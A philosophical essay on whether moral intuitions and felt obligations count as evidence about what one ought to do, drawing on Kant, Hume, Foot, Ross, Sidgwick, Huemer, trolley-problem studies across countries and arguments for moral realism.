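# Moral intuitions as evidence, and what behaviour can show about what people think they ought to do

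## Wanting, judging that one ought, and acting

People often think they ought to do something they do not want to do, and they often then fail to do it. Philosophers have long asked whether such a thought is evidence of what is right or valuable, or only of the person's upbringing and feelings. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists try to infer what people value from what they choose. Both inquiries have to account for the differences between what a person wants, what she thinks she ought to do, and what she does.

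Ana finds a wallet with 200 dollars in it. She wants to keep the money, judges that she ought to return the wallet, and keeps the money.

Ana's case involves four separate things: her inclination, her ought-judgement, what she does, and what she really ought to do, if there is any such fact. An inclination is any desire, liking or aversion that moves a person towards or away from an action. An ought-judgement is a person's judgement that they should do something whether or not they want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021), a survey of what moral experience is like from the inside, describes a moral judgement as the experience of actually thinking a moral proposition about oneself or others.

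These can easily vary independently. A second finder, with the same wish for the money and the same judgement, might hand the wallet in. A third might keep it, like Ana, but with a clear conscience, because he disagrees with her and thinks finders are keepers. Or suppose the owner stole those 200 dollars from Ana the week before, and she does not know it. Her wanting, judging and acting would be the same, but perhaps it would no longer be true that she ought to give the money back.

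What Ana wants, judges and does are facts about her, and no number of such facts entails that she ought to return the wallet. In Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" without explaining the step. He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that somebody should give a reason why it follows from statements that do not contain it. Even a full description of the wallet, the owner's loss, the law on lost property and Ana's own thoughts does not entail that she ought to return it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that people ought to return what others have lost, which already contains an "ought". Hume's complaint is about deduction, so it leaves open whether Ana's judgement could be evidence of what she ought to do, as a thermometer reading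 is evidence of a fever without entailing one. But anyone who uses her judgement as evidence needs to explain how it is connected to what she ought to do.

### The same act from different motives

The best-known examples of one act with several possible motives come from the German philosopher Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same fixed price. Kant says this honest service is not enough to show that he acts from duty, because in a busy trade his own advantage requires a fixed price. There is also no reason to suppose that he loves his customers. Velleman retells the story with two shopkeepers whom a customer could not tell apart. One gives correct change to attract business, and the other would rather shortchange people but refrains solely because he is not permitted to.

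Kant thought the shopkeeper was an easy case, because a man who is honest for profit plainly has a motive other than duty. The case is harder when a person directly enjoys doing what duty requires. Kant's example is a man so sympathetic by temperament that he takes pleasure in spreading joy. This man's kindness deserves praise and encouragement, Kant thinks, but has no true moral worth. Kant then supposes that grief clouds the man's mind until other people's distress no longer touches him, though he can still help. If the man tears himself out of his numbness and helps without any inclination, only because it is his duty, Kant says the act has "authentic moral worth" for the first time.

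Kant's example involves two claims, and one can be true without the other. Many have disputed the claim about moral worth. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), objected that a man who wants other people's good already has the end that charity serves, so it is no accident when his kindness helps them. She thought Kant missed this because he believed that people do everything except their duty for their own pleasure. Her objection does not affect the other claim, which is about evidence. The people whom the man in Kant's example helps before his grief see the same act of kindness as those he helps afterwards, and neither group can tell his motive from it.

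Kant held that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out that a hidden impulse of self-love was the real motive when a person credits himself with a nobler one, since moral worth depends on "the inner principles, which one does not see". He concluded only that experience can never supply a certain example of someone acting from duty, which leaves open that people sometimes do. But behaviour can be evidence without providing certainty. If the shopkeeper kept to his fixed price in a town where no one could ever find him out, the explanation from advantage would be much weaker, though still possible.

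Kant set aside acts that go against duty, because nobody could have done them from duty. But they are no better evidence of what a person thinks she ought to do than dutiful acts are. Someone who keeps a wallet she found may think she ought to return it, think it is permissible to keep it, or never have considered the question. Psychologists have tried to measure how often people act against their own moral judgement, and they could not do so from the acts alone.

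### Moral, prudential and conventional oughts

Not every "ought" is a moral one. Ana ought to go to the dentist. According to an old rule of etiquette, she ought to answer a formal third-person invitation in the third person. Neither is much like her thought about the wallet, though the difference is not easy to explain.

Kant divided practical instructions into rules of skill, counsels of prudence and commands of morality. Rules of skill tell people how to reach whatever end they have, and in that respect the physician's recipe for a cure and the poisoner's recipe for a certain death are equally good. Counsels of prudence concern happiness, the one end Kant thought everybody has. Both are hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do given that she wants something. Kant called moral commands categorical because they require an act without reference to any further end.

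People can be reluctant to do what is prudent, and can give in to that reluctance, just as they can with what is moral. Reluctance therefore does not distinguish moral oughts from prudential ones. *Evaluative Beliefs First*, Bramble's paper on how desires relate to beliefs about value, gives a trip to the dentist as an ordinary example of something that a person can apparently think good without wanting it at all. Kant describes a man with gout who eats what tastes good and puts up with the pain that follows, because he prefers a pleasure he can be sure of to a health he cannot count on.

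Foot offered a better test, which is to ask what would make a speaker withdraw the "ought". Suppose we believe a traveller is going home and tell him that he should catch a certain train. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. Nobody withdraws a moral "should" for that sort of reason. When Ana points out that she does not care about the wallet's owner, she gives us no reason to say that she may keep it after all.

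This separates the moral ought from advice that depends on what somebody wants, but, as Foot pointed out, it does not separate it from etiquette. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take this back on learning that the member is about to resign and doesn't care what the club thinks, because the rule still applies to the member. So an ought can apply to a person whatever he wants and still have no special authority over him, and Foot could find no proof that morality has more authority than etiquette. On her account, a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules is guilty of villainy, but he need not be inconsistent or irrational.

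Psychologists distinguish moral judgements from conventional ones by asking about the source of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the method to Elliot Turiel, who from the 1970s gave children short stories about familiar misdeeds, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pyjamas to school. He then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or another country. By their fourth birthday most children said that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas would not. A psychologist could ask Ana whether it would still be wrong to keep the wallet if her town repealed its rules on lost property, or if she had found it in a country that never had any. If she says it would, she is making what Turiel counted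 as a moral judgement.

This test does not always give clear results. Turiel expected the moral pattern of answers to go with harm, injustice or the violation of rights. But Shaun Nichols found something like the moral pattern when people were asked about a man who spits in his water glass at dinner before drinking from it. Many condemned this even if the hosts had said that anyone could do it. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anybody. 71% of their participants thought that it had affected the other guests, so harm may have been the reason. But two studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues found the moral pattern for many acts that the participants themselves called harmless, in a set that included cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that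 the distinction matters much to philosophers interested in moral judgement, and surveys research that has led many to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement.

This matters less for Ana, because taking other people's property is a standard example on which the test gives clear results. The problems arise in cases of disgust and taboo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a confusion in some of the psychological literature that matters more for her case, between "moral" as the opposite of "non-moral" and "moral" as the opposite of "immoral". Ana's answers to Turiel's questions could show that her judgement is a moral one rather than a matter of manners, but not that it is correct.

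### Whether an ought-judgement is a kind of desire

Ana's judgement that she ought to return the wallet seems to be more than a desire to return it that competes with her desire for the money. If the judgement were just her strongest desire, then keeping the wallet would be good evidence that she never made it. That seems wrong, because she may be entirely confident that she ought to return the wallet and feel hardly any desire to do so. The judgement also remains when the desire is gone. When Ana stops wanting coffee, she has no reason to make any, but when she stops caring about the wallet's owner, she still judges that she ought to return it, and she may think worse of herself for her indifference. Finally, her judgement commits her to thinking that a stranger in the same position ought to return the wallet too, whereas wanting the money commits her to nothing about strangers.

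A further reason sometimes given, that an argument can change Ana's judgement but not a craving, is weaker than it looks, because desires also respond to information. Hume describes a fruit that seems delicious from a distance but is in fact disagreeable, and a person who learns this will normally stop wanting it.

The standard reply to all of this is Hume's own view that the judgement is a special kind of desire, or something close to one. Moral opinions move people to act, he argued, but reason, which discovers what is true and false, moves nobody by itself, so moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice, until you look within yourself and find "a sentiment of disapprobation". Such sentiments differ from ordinary liking and disliking.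 Moral approval is a distinct kind of pleasure, just as the pleasure of music is distinct from that of wine, and people feel it only when they consider a character in general, apart from their own interest. It is often so gentle that they mistake it for a thought. They also correct it for distance. A man may love his diligent servant more warmly than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without ranking the servant's character higher, because he knows how he would feel about Brutus up close.

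Hume's successors tend to speak of desires, though Hume himself wrote of sentiments. On their view, Ana's judgement might be a calm and general desire that people, herself included, return what others have lost. That would explain why it covers strangers, why it does not feel like an appetite, why it outlasts her moods, and how it can lose to a more intensely felt desire for 200 dollars.

Humeans have difficulty saying which calm and general desires count as ought-judgements. Someone can have a steady wish that everybody would plant trees without thinking that anybody ought to. A Humean will probably add a further condition, such as a readiness to feel guilt and to blame others, but must then explain guilt and blame without appealing to the ought-judgement. Those who take the judgement to be a belief must either explain how a belief can move anyone to act or find a desire for it to work with.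 Bramble takes the second course. He proposes that each of us has one basic desire, that things should go better rather than worse, and that every other desire combines this one with a belief that something would be good in some way. On his theory, even Ana's wish for the money includes a judgement of value.

Nobody has settled this dispute, but both sides need to distinguish Ana's wish for the money from her judgement about the wallet, whatever they conclude that judgement consists of.

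### What Ana's judgement might be

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, could make them true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates modern metaethics to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), in which Moore separated theories about which things are good from theories about the concept "good". Four positions matter most for Ana.

According to moral realism, Ana's judgement is a belief about a moral fact, and it is true if she ought to return the wallet. Whether she ought to does not depend on what she or anybody else feels or thinks.

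Constructivists agree that the judgement is a belief and can be true, but they hold that its truth comes from the standpoint of people who deliberate. Roughly, Ana ought to return the wallet if sound reasoning from her own commitments requires it, or if principles that suitably placed people would agree on require it. Without any such standpoint, there would be no fact about what she ought to do.

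According to expressivists, the judgement is a practical attitude, something like being against keeping the wallet, and Ana expresses that attitude when she says "I ought to return it". They don't think she is describing a moral fact, although many of them accept that what she says can be called true.

Error theorists agree with realists that Ana means she objectively ought to return the wallet, whatever anyone's attitudes. But they think there are no facts about what anyone objectively ought to do, so her judgement and all others of that kind are false.

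Hume does not fit neatly into any of these. He wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this means that Ana's judgement reports her own feeling and is true whenever she has it, so two people who disagree about the wallet could both be right. Expressivists agree that moral judgements involve such feelings, but they think the judgements express the feelings rather than report them.

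Which position is correct affects what Ana's judgement could be evidence of. It is at least evidence of what she feels and how her parents raised her. Some philosophers think it is also evidence about what she ought to do, and some of them base this view on the experience of feeling bound to do what one does not want to do.

An observer sees a woman pick up a wallet and walk away with 200 dollars. She may care more about money than about honesty, she may see nothing wrong in keeping what she finds, or she may have just done something she thinks she ought not to have done. The second question is what, if anything, the observer could learn from her behaviour about which explanation is correct.

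## How a moral intuition can count as evidence

A person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to her and she has not inferred it from her other beliefs. Ana has one if, when she thinks about the wallet, it simply seems to her that she ought to return it. If she instead worked this out from a rule about other people's property, her judgement depends on that rule. Moral philosophers use intuitions to test general principles, much as scientists use observations to test theories.

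An intuition can take time to form. McMahan, in *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, says a person may have to study a complicated case for some time before it strikes her one way or the other, as she might with a complicated work of art. Something can also seem true to a person who doesn't believe it. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, compares intuitions with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. In the same way, a killing may seem wrong to a convinced utilitarian, who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, even while he believes the killing is right.

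### What the trolley cases test

The most familiar examples are the trolley cases. Philippa Foot introduced the first of them in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later varied it.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. In the transplant case, five patients will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them by killing a healthy patient and giving them his organs.

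According to one principle, when some people will die whatever you do, you should do what leaves the fewest dead. This implies that the bystander should turn the trolley and push the man, and that the surgeon should kill the patient. McMahan reports that virtually all his students think it permissible to turn the trolley, and virtually all think it wrong to kill the patient. If they are right about the patient, the principle is false. Someone who wants to keep it has to reject the intuition or find a consequence that the description left out, for example that people would stop going to hospital if surgeons did this. The usual response is to ask whether killing the patient would still be wrong if nobody would ever find out.

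The opposite principle, that one must never kill an innocent person even to save others, gives the right answer about the surgeon but forbids the bystander to turn the trolley. So the students' two verdicts count against both principles. They fit a third, that killing someone as a means of saving others is harder to justify than killing him as a side effect. The man on the side track dies as a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he weren't there. The healthy patient and the man on the bridge would be killed as a means of saving the five.

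But the bystander on the bridge also has to use his hands, and perhaps that is why pushing seems worse. The loop case separates these explanations. The side track now curves back towards the five, and the trolley would reach them if it didn't hit the one person and stop. His death now saves the five, but nobody has to push him. If turning the trolley seems about as bad here as pushing the man, that supports the principle about means. If it seems about as acceptable as in the switch case, the pushing probably matters more. The comparison is imperfect because many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or only foreseen.

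McMahan's students could rarely say what distinguished the cases they judged differently, which suggests that they were not applying a principle they already held. If they had been, testing a principle against their verdicts would only have meant testing it against another principle. Their verdicts are therefore more useful for testing principles, although they could still be false.

### Whether the case or the theory should give way

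A utilitarian could accept that killing the patient seems wrong, but reject that intuition rather than utilitarianism. McMahan describes two ways of doing moral philosophy, and whether this reply is acceptable depends on which one we use. On the Intuitive Approach, we begin with the moral beliefs we are most confident of and work towards a theory, which we expect to reach only near the end. On the Theoretical Approach, we first find the correct moral theory, on grounds other than its agreement with our intuitions, and then ask what it implies about particular cases.

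He illustrates the first with abortion. Someone who distrusts her opinion about it, perhaps because it came from a religious education she has since rejected, can start from a more secure judgment, such as the judgment that killing an adult human being is far worse than killing a lizard. She can then ask why. It seems worse to kill a dog than a lizard, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. Yet it does not seem worse to kill a genius than a dullard, or a young person than an old one, so when the victim is a person, the size of the loss cannot be the whole explanation. Once she has a better explanation, she can ask whether it applies to a fetus.

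Peter Singer recommended the second approach in 1974. He suggested assuming that our particular moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive, and that we would therefore do best to forget them. Whether such origins discredit an intuition is a separate, large question. McMahan replies that moral theories are no better supported than intuitions. Physics has overturned many obvious beliefs about matter and motion, and we accept this because physical theories explain and predict so much and give us control over nature. No moral theory has a comparable record, and philosophers do not even agree on what would justify one. So when a compelling intuition conflicts with a moral theory, we have no general reason to side with the theory.

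This is a good argument against dismissing intuitions because they conflict with a theory. But the argument is comparative, and an intuition can be more credible than a weak theory and still be very weak evidence. McMahan accepts that doubts about theory don't justify confidence in intuitions, and that intuitions need positive support of their own.

### Sidgwick, Ross and Huemer

One way to say something positive is to set an entrance test. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gave four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet before we can accept it with the highest certainty attainable:

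1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people, whom we have no more reason to suspect of error than ourselves, do not deny it.

The second condition is there because people easily mistake strong feelings and familiar opinions for intuitions. Sidgwick observed that most people see at a glance what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, and notice only on reflection that custom ultimately decides what is polite. A claim about what we ought to do can therefore seem obvious even when it rests only on convention.

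Sidgwick thought that the rules of ordinary morality failed his test. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, as long as the rule is left vague. But suppose you made a promise to someone who has since died and cannot release you from it, and circumstances have changed radically. A rule precise enough to settle whether you are still bound needs so many qualifications that it no longer seems self-evident, and people no longer agree about it. Ordinary rules also conflict with one another, and Sidgwick took a conflict as proof that at least one of the rules was wrong as stated.

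W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the next generation, answered the point about collisions by arguing that rules such as "keep your promises" state prima facie duties, which always have some moral weight but which other duties can outweigh. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) lists seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, repaying kindness, giving people the happiness they merit, promoting the good of others, improving one's own character and not harming others. In Ross's example, you are on your way to meet a friend, as you promised, when you come across the victims of a serious accident. Other things being equal, you ought to meet your friend, and other things being equal, you ought to help the victims. Both claims are true, and they are consistent. If you stop to help, you should still feel some compunction about breaking your promise,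 and you may owe your friend something for it.

In *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, Hurka (2014) argues that Sidgwick's case against ordinary morality fails largely because he lacked this idea. He adds that Sidgwick's axioms have the same fault Sidgwick found in everyone else's. The axioms are intuitive and widely shared when read as claims about what we ought to do other things being equal, but then they are too weak to establish that only consequences matter. Reading them as claims about what we ought to do all things considered makes them strong enough but no longer intuitive. Hurka concedes that Ross's theory is sometimes indeterminate, because it has no precise rule for weighing one duty against another.

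Ross's distinction also limits what the transplant case can show. The verdict that the surgeon must not kill the patient refutes the principle that we should always minimise deaths. It does not refute the claim that saving five lives is a strong reason to act, since the duty not to harm may outweigh that reason here. Ross thought that a mature person could see for herself that having made a promise is a reason to keep it, but that she could have only a probable opinion about what she ought to do, all things considered, in a complicated case. If he was right, a verdict on a whole trolley case is weaker evidence than an intuition about one of the considerations in it.

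According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. The American philosopher Michael Huemer defended intuitionism in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). His principle of phenomenal conservatism explains why both might be data. It holds that if something seems true to someone, she has at least some justification for believing it, in the absence of defeaters.

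A defeater is a consideration that removes or reduces this justification. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, as when a ruler shows that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal. Others are reasons to distrust the seeming, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who knows that arrowheads distort apparent length should not rely on her eyes, even before she measures the lines. Slave owners to whom slavery seemed acceptable had a defeater of this second kind, because they profited from slavery and people readily approve of what profits them.

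Sidgwick's conditions and Huemer's principle conflict less than they seem to, because Sidgwick was asking when a proposition deserves the greatest certainty we can have, while Huemer is asking when we have any justification at all. An intuition that fails Sidgwick's fourth condition because many sensible people reject it could still be some evidence.

Critics of Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism, think it is too permissive. For example, if it seems plainly wrong to a man raised among bigots for people of different races to marry, and he has never met a reason to doubt this, the principle gives him some justification for believing it. Huemer can reply that people are often justified in believing falsehoods, and that the man will meet defeaters as soon as he looks for them. That reply reasonably addresses whether the man is to blame for his belief, but someone who wants to know whether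 interracial marriage is wrong needs to know how likely such a seeming is to be true.

### How far one intuition should move us

Probability theory gives a way to put this. An intuition is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

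odds after the intuition = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that, before consulting her intuitions, Ana thinks a certain kind of act is as likely to be wrong as not, so her prior odds that it is wrong are 1. Such acts seem wrong to her with probability 0.8 if they are wrong and 0.4 if they are not. If the act seems wrong to her, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so her odds rise from 1 to 2, which is a probability of 2/3.

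The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. In a hypothetical set of 200 acts, 100 are wrong. Of those, 80 seem wrong to her, and so do 40 of the 100 that aren't wrong. So 120 acts seem wrong to her, and 80 of them, or two in three, are wrong.

A second person, Ben, considers the same acts. He is as reliable as Ana, and his errors are independent of hers. Of the 80 wrong acts that seem wrong to Ana, 64 also seem wrong to him, as do 16 of her 40 mistakes. They therefore agree that 80 acts are wrong, and 64 of those are wrong, so the probability that an act is wrong when they agree it is wrong is 0.8. But if Ben just repeats Ana's judgments, he agrees with her about all 120 acts that seem wrong to her, and the probability stays at 0.67. Real people usually fall somewhere between these two cases, because they share parents, teachers and churches, and belong to the same species.

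If Ben judges independently and disagrees, 16 of the 80 wrong acts and 24 of the 40 others remain, so the probability that the act is wrong falls to 16/40, or 0.4. It drops below one half because, with these numbers, wrong acts seldom fail to seem wrong, so Ben's not seeing the act as wrong is stronger evidence than Ana's seeing it as wrong. If each of them instead noticed 70% of wrong acts and wrongly condemned 30% of the others, their opposing judgements would cancel out and leave the probability at one half, the neutrality that Sidgwick thought disagreement with an equally trustworthy mind should produce.

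How much an intuition should change someone's view also depends on their starting odds. Someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 9 and then has the intuition should raise its probability only from 0.1 to about 0.18. An error theorist, who is certain that no act is objectively wrong, has prior odds of zero, which no number of intuitions can raise. So the calculation shows only how someone who takes seriously the possibility of moral facts should respond to intuitions, not that there are any such facts for intuitions to be about.

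### The calibration objection

Ana's 0.8 and 0.4 were invented. Robert Cummins, an American philosopher of mind, argued in 1998 that philosophers have no way of replacing such numbers with real ones. We trust an instrument after we have calibrated it by comparing its readings with something we know by other means. Someone who doubts a telescope can point it at a distant church and then walk to the church to check. To calibrate moral intuition, we would need a list of acts that we knew to be wrong without relying on moral intuition. Nobody has such a list, and anyone who did would not need the intuitions. Cummins thought we should not treat intuition as evidence until we have calibrated it.

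The usual reply is that perception and memory cannot meet this demand either. The person who walks to the church has to look at it when she gets there, and someone who checks her memory against a diary has to remember that the diary is hers and what its words mean. If we could trust a source only after calibrating it without using it, we could trust no source, including the source of our belief that evidence requires calibration.

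This succeeds against the demand in its most general form, because nobody can check all her ways of finding things out without using any of them. But perception passes many narrower tests, and it is not obvious that moral intuition passes any. We can check sight against touch, or against a ruler, which is how we know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. We read the ruler by sight too, but in a way that the illusion does not affect. Perception also leads us to make predictions that can fail, as when a man stumbles because he saw a step where there was none. If the surgeon's killing is in fact permissible, no failed prediction of this kind will reveal the mistake to people who think it is wrong.

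We can partly test a person's moral intuitions without an independent measure of right and wrong. We can ask whether they are consistent, whether they survive when she is calm and well informed, and whether they change when she stands to gain. These tests can expose an unreliable intuition, but they are much less able to confirm a reliable one, because a consistent, calm and disinterested person may still be wrong. Past errors, such as the belief that slavery is acceptable, can also suggest how a financial interest leads people astray. But we know that slavery is wrong partly by moral intuition, so this checks some intuitions against others.

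Agreement between independent people is more promising evidence. If two people who have never met and have no common upbringing keep giving the same answers, their agreement needs an explanation. The answers may be true, or the two people may have inherited the same dispositions. We cannot tell from the agreement alone which explanation is correct.

McMahan avoids some of this difficulty by claiming less in his own account of intuition. He thinks that our intuitions about cases express deeper principles that we already hold without being aware of them, and he compares finding these principles to the way linguists discover grammatical rules that speakers follow but cannot state. The method works very well for grammar. If competent speakers of English find a sentence unacceptable, they can hardly all be wrong, because English grammar is largely a matter of what its speakers find acceptable.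 Constructivists might say something similar about ethics, but realists cannot, because they think everybody could be wrong about the surgeon. McMahan asks why we should think the principles uncovered in this way are reliable, and his most direct answer is that there may be nothing deeper that could justify them.

So the parallel with perception is enough to justify giving Ana's intuition some weight before anyone has calibrated it, but not enough to justify the likelihood ratio of 2. She also has much less help in correcting her moral mistakes than her visual ones.

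### Disagreement across countries

Disagreement is the easiest defeater to measure. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the switch, loop and footbridge cases on a popular website and analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. Every participant saw all three cases in random order and said what a man in blue should do.

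| Case | Average share in favour of sacrificing one to save five |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

In all 42 countries, participants favoured the sacrifice most often in the switch case and least often in the footbridge case. Making the one person's death the means of saving the others lowered support for the sacrifice by 9 percentage points, and having to push him lowered it by a further 21. Physical force therefore seems to influence people's verdicts more than the principle about means does, which makes it harder to use the verdicts as support for that principle.

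About half of this sample thought the man should be pushed, though philosophers have often written as though everybody agreed that pushing him is wrong. Everyone answered all three questions, so the averages limit how many people can have drawn the famous distinction by favouring turning the trolley but not pushing the man. The figure must be at least 30%, which is the difference between 81% and 51%, and at most 49%, because only 49% were against pushing. Although the same order appears in every country, most people in a typical country may therefore have given the same answer to both questions. Some of them may have thought pushing was worse but still right, which a choice between two answers cannot record.

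Participants chose to visit the website and were not typical of their countries. Among the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Ross might have wanted to hear only from the thoughtful and well educated, but this sample divided about evenly on the footbridge case even though most of its members had been to college. One could object that a click on a website records an answer, not an intuition, and Kauppinen denies that survey responses are intuitions in his sense. But this objection would also rule out using the agreement on the order of the cases as evidence of people's intuitions.

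Later studies have also found that people favour the sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Bago and colleagues, in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), found an effect of physical force in every group of cultures they studied. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later paper, reports that Bago and colleagues' participants showed this difference between the two cases in all 45 countries. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found it among both English and Chinese participants, though the Chinese participants were less willing to turn the trolley.

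Awad and colleagues think the common order reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. They may well be right, but that would make the agreement weaker evidence. If 70,000 people make the same judgment because they all inherited the same aversion to using force on others, they are more like Ben repeating what Ana said than like 70,000 independent witnesses.

The overall willingness to sacrifice one person varied much more between countries. It was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 in the switch case. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who favour the sacrifice look less trustworthy to others, and that this matters more to those who cannot easily replace their friends. A correlation between countries cannot establish that. But if they are right, some people reject the sacrifice because accepting it would make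 them look less trustworthy, which has no obvious connection with whether the sacrifice is right.

All these participants could use a computer and read one of the languages on offer. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, instead interviewed adults in a farming village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. In their first study, 93.5% said they would pull the switch and 78.1% said they would push the man. With about 32 people answering each question, that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the trolley with a cattle stampede, the difference was larger, with 93.9% saying they would close a gate and 62.1% saying they would push a man into the cattle's path. In a second study, 120 villagers rated the decision on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The ratings for pulling the switch and pushing the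 man were almost equal, at 3.70 and 3.64. So the order found in 42 countries may be weaker or absent in some communities. However, the answers were not very stable. Among villagers who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

Winking and Koster also recorded what people said while they answered. One villager remarked that five deaths would be a great burden on the community because burying everybody is a lot of work. Winking and Koster contrast the village with the Yali of Papua, who rarely chose to sacrifice the one man in an earlier study by Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues. Sorokowski's team thought this was largely because the Yali expected his relatives to take revenge. If so, a Yali farmer who lets the five die and a Nicaraguan farmer who saves them may both be trying to keep the number of deaths down. They disagree about what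 would happen next, and neither gives Ana a reason to doubt that it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

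## Whether feeling obliged against one's desires is evidence of objective value

Unlike a judgement about what a stranger ought to do in a trolley case, Ana's judgement about the wallet is about what she herself must do, and following it would cost her 200 dollars. To many people, such a judgement feels more like an order than an opinion. Some philosophers think this feeling is evidence that certain things matter regardless of what anyone wants. One of them, Jonathan Dancy, wrote in 1986 that the argument from this feeling was perhaps the only argument for moral realism, because realists' other arguments are attacks on rival views or replies to objections.

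### What it is like to feel a demand

The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum described the experience in *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). He thought that when a person judges that she ought to do something about the situation in front of her, she feels a demand on her. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, quotes his description of this demand as seeming to come from outside us and to be independent of us. Mandelbaum called such judgements direct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasted them with removed judgements, which concern other people, one's own past or somebody's character. Ana makes a direct judgement while holding the wallet, and an observer who condemns her makes a removed one.

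Horgan and Timmons (2018), in *Gripped by authority*, take an example from Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. Clive Linley, a composer who cannot finish his symphony, goes hiking in the Lake District. He is writing down an idea that has finally come to him for the finale when he hears a man and a woman quarrelling. He sees the man bring her to the ground and drag her by the ankle while she screams. Clive thinks for a moment that he absolutely must help her. It also crosses his mind that the man might attack him, or that the couple might both resent him. He hurries away because he would otherwise lose the melody, and later he tells himself that he is feeling excitement, not shame. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that Clive knows how weak these excuses are, and that he really does feel shame afterwards.

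The account of Clive's experience comes mainly from Jean Hampton's posthumous book *The Authority of Reason*, which tries to describe what it is like to recognise that a reason has authority. On her view, a reason can have authority even when better reasons outweigh it, when it moves the person only weakly, or when the person despises the act it supports. She wrote that reasons "feel like orders", with an inescapable rightness about them. In Clive's case, he feels pulled towards thinking that he must help a woman in danger. The pull seems to come from her danger and to apply to him whatever he wants and whatever the local customs are. He cannot stop himself judging that he must help, and the judgement moves him a little, though not enough.

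Not everyone who writes about "moral experience" means the felt demand. McGrath points out that Robert Audi and Uriah Kriegel mainly mean emotions such as indignation and guilt, while Garrett Cullity seems to mean moral judgements. A person can also judge that she ought to do something and feel almost nothing. So even if an argument from the felt demand works for Clive's judgement, it does not automatically cover every ought-judgement.

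### From the experience to moral facts

Dancy's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We experience actions and people as having moral properties, such as wrongness, that belong to the world.
2. We should take the world to be as we experience it, unless we have a reason not to.
3. We have no sufficient reason to think that our moral experience misleads us.
4. So actions and people probably have such properties.

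The second premise is close to phenomenal conservatism, Huemer's principle that what seems true to someone is to some extent justified for her.

David Brink's version, from 1989, relies less on how things look and more on what people do.

1. People assert moral claims, wonder what the right answer is, disagree about it and admit past mistakes, much as they do when they investigate facts.
2. The easiest explanation is that they are investigating moral facts that do not depend on their beliefs.
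3. We should accept the easiest explanation until somebody finds a better one.
4. So we should accept moral realism until somebody gives a good argument against it.

Both arguments put the burden of proof on realism's opponents. Don Loeb, an American philosopher, argued in 2007 that neither side bears it. He thought that Brink had confused explaining a practice with justifying it, an easy mistake because the phrase "make sense of" can mean either. People pray to God whether or not God exists, and moral inquiry could likewise be an attempt to discover moral facts even if there were none. We need to explain why people deliberate and argue about morality, but we need not assume that they are right to do so as they do. If Brink means that moral facts would justify the practice, his point supports realism only if the practice is justified, which error theorists deny. If he means that moral facts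 would explain the practice, he has to show how. Whether moral facts explain anything is one of the main questions in dispute, so Loeb thought that nobody could base a presumption on a particular answer to it.

Dancy's second premise seems to avoid this, because it lets us trust an experience before we have explained it. Loeb objected that if it seems to you that the next number drawn in a lottery will be even, this gives you no reason at all to believe it will be.

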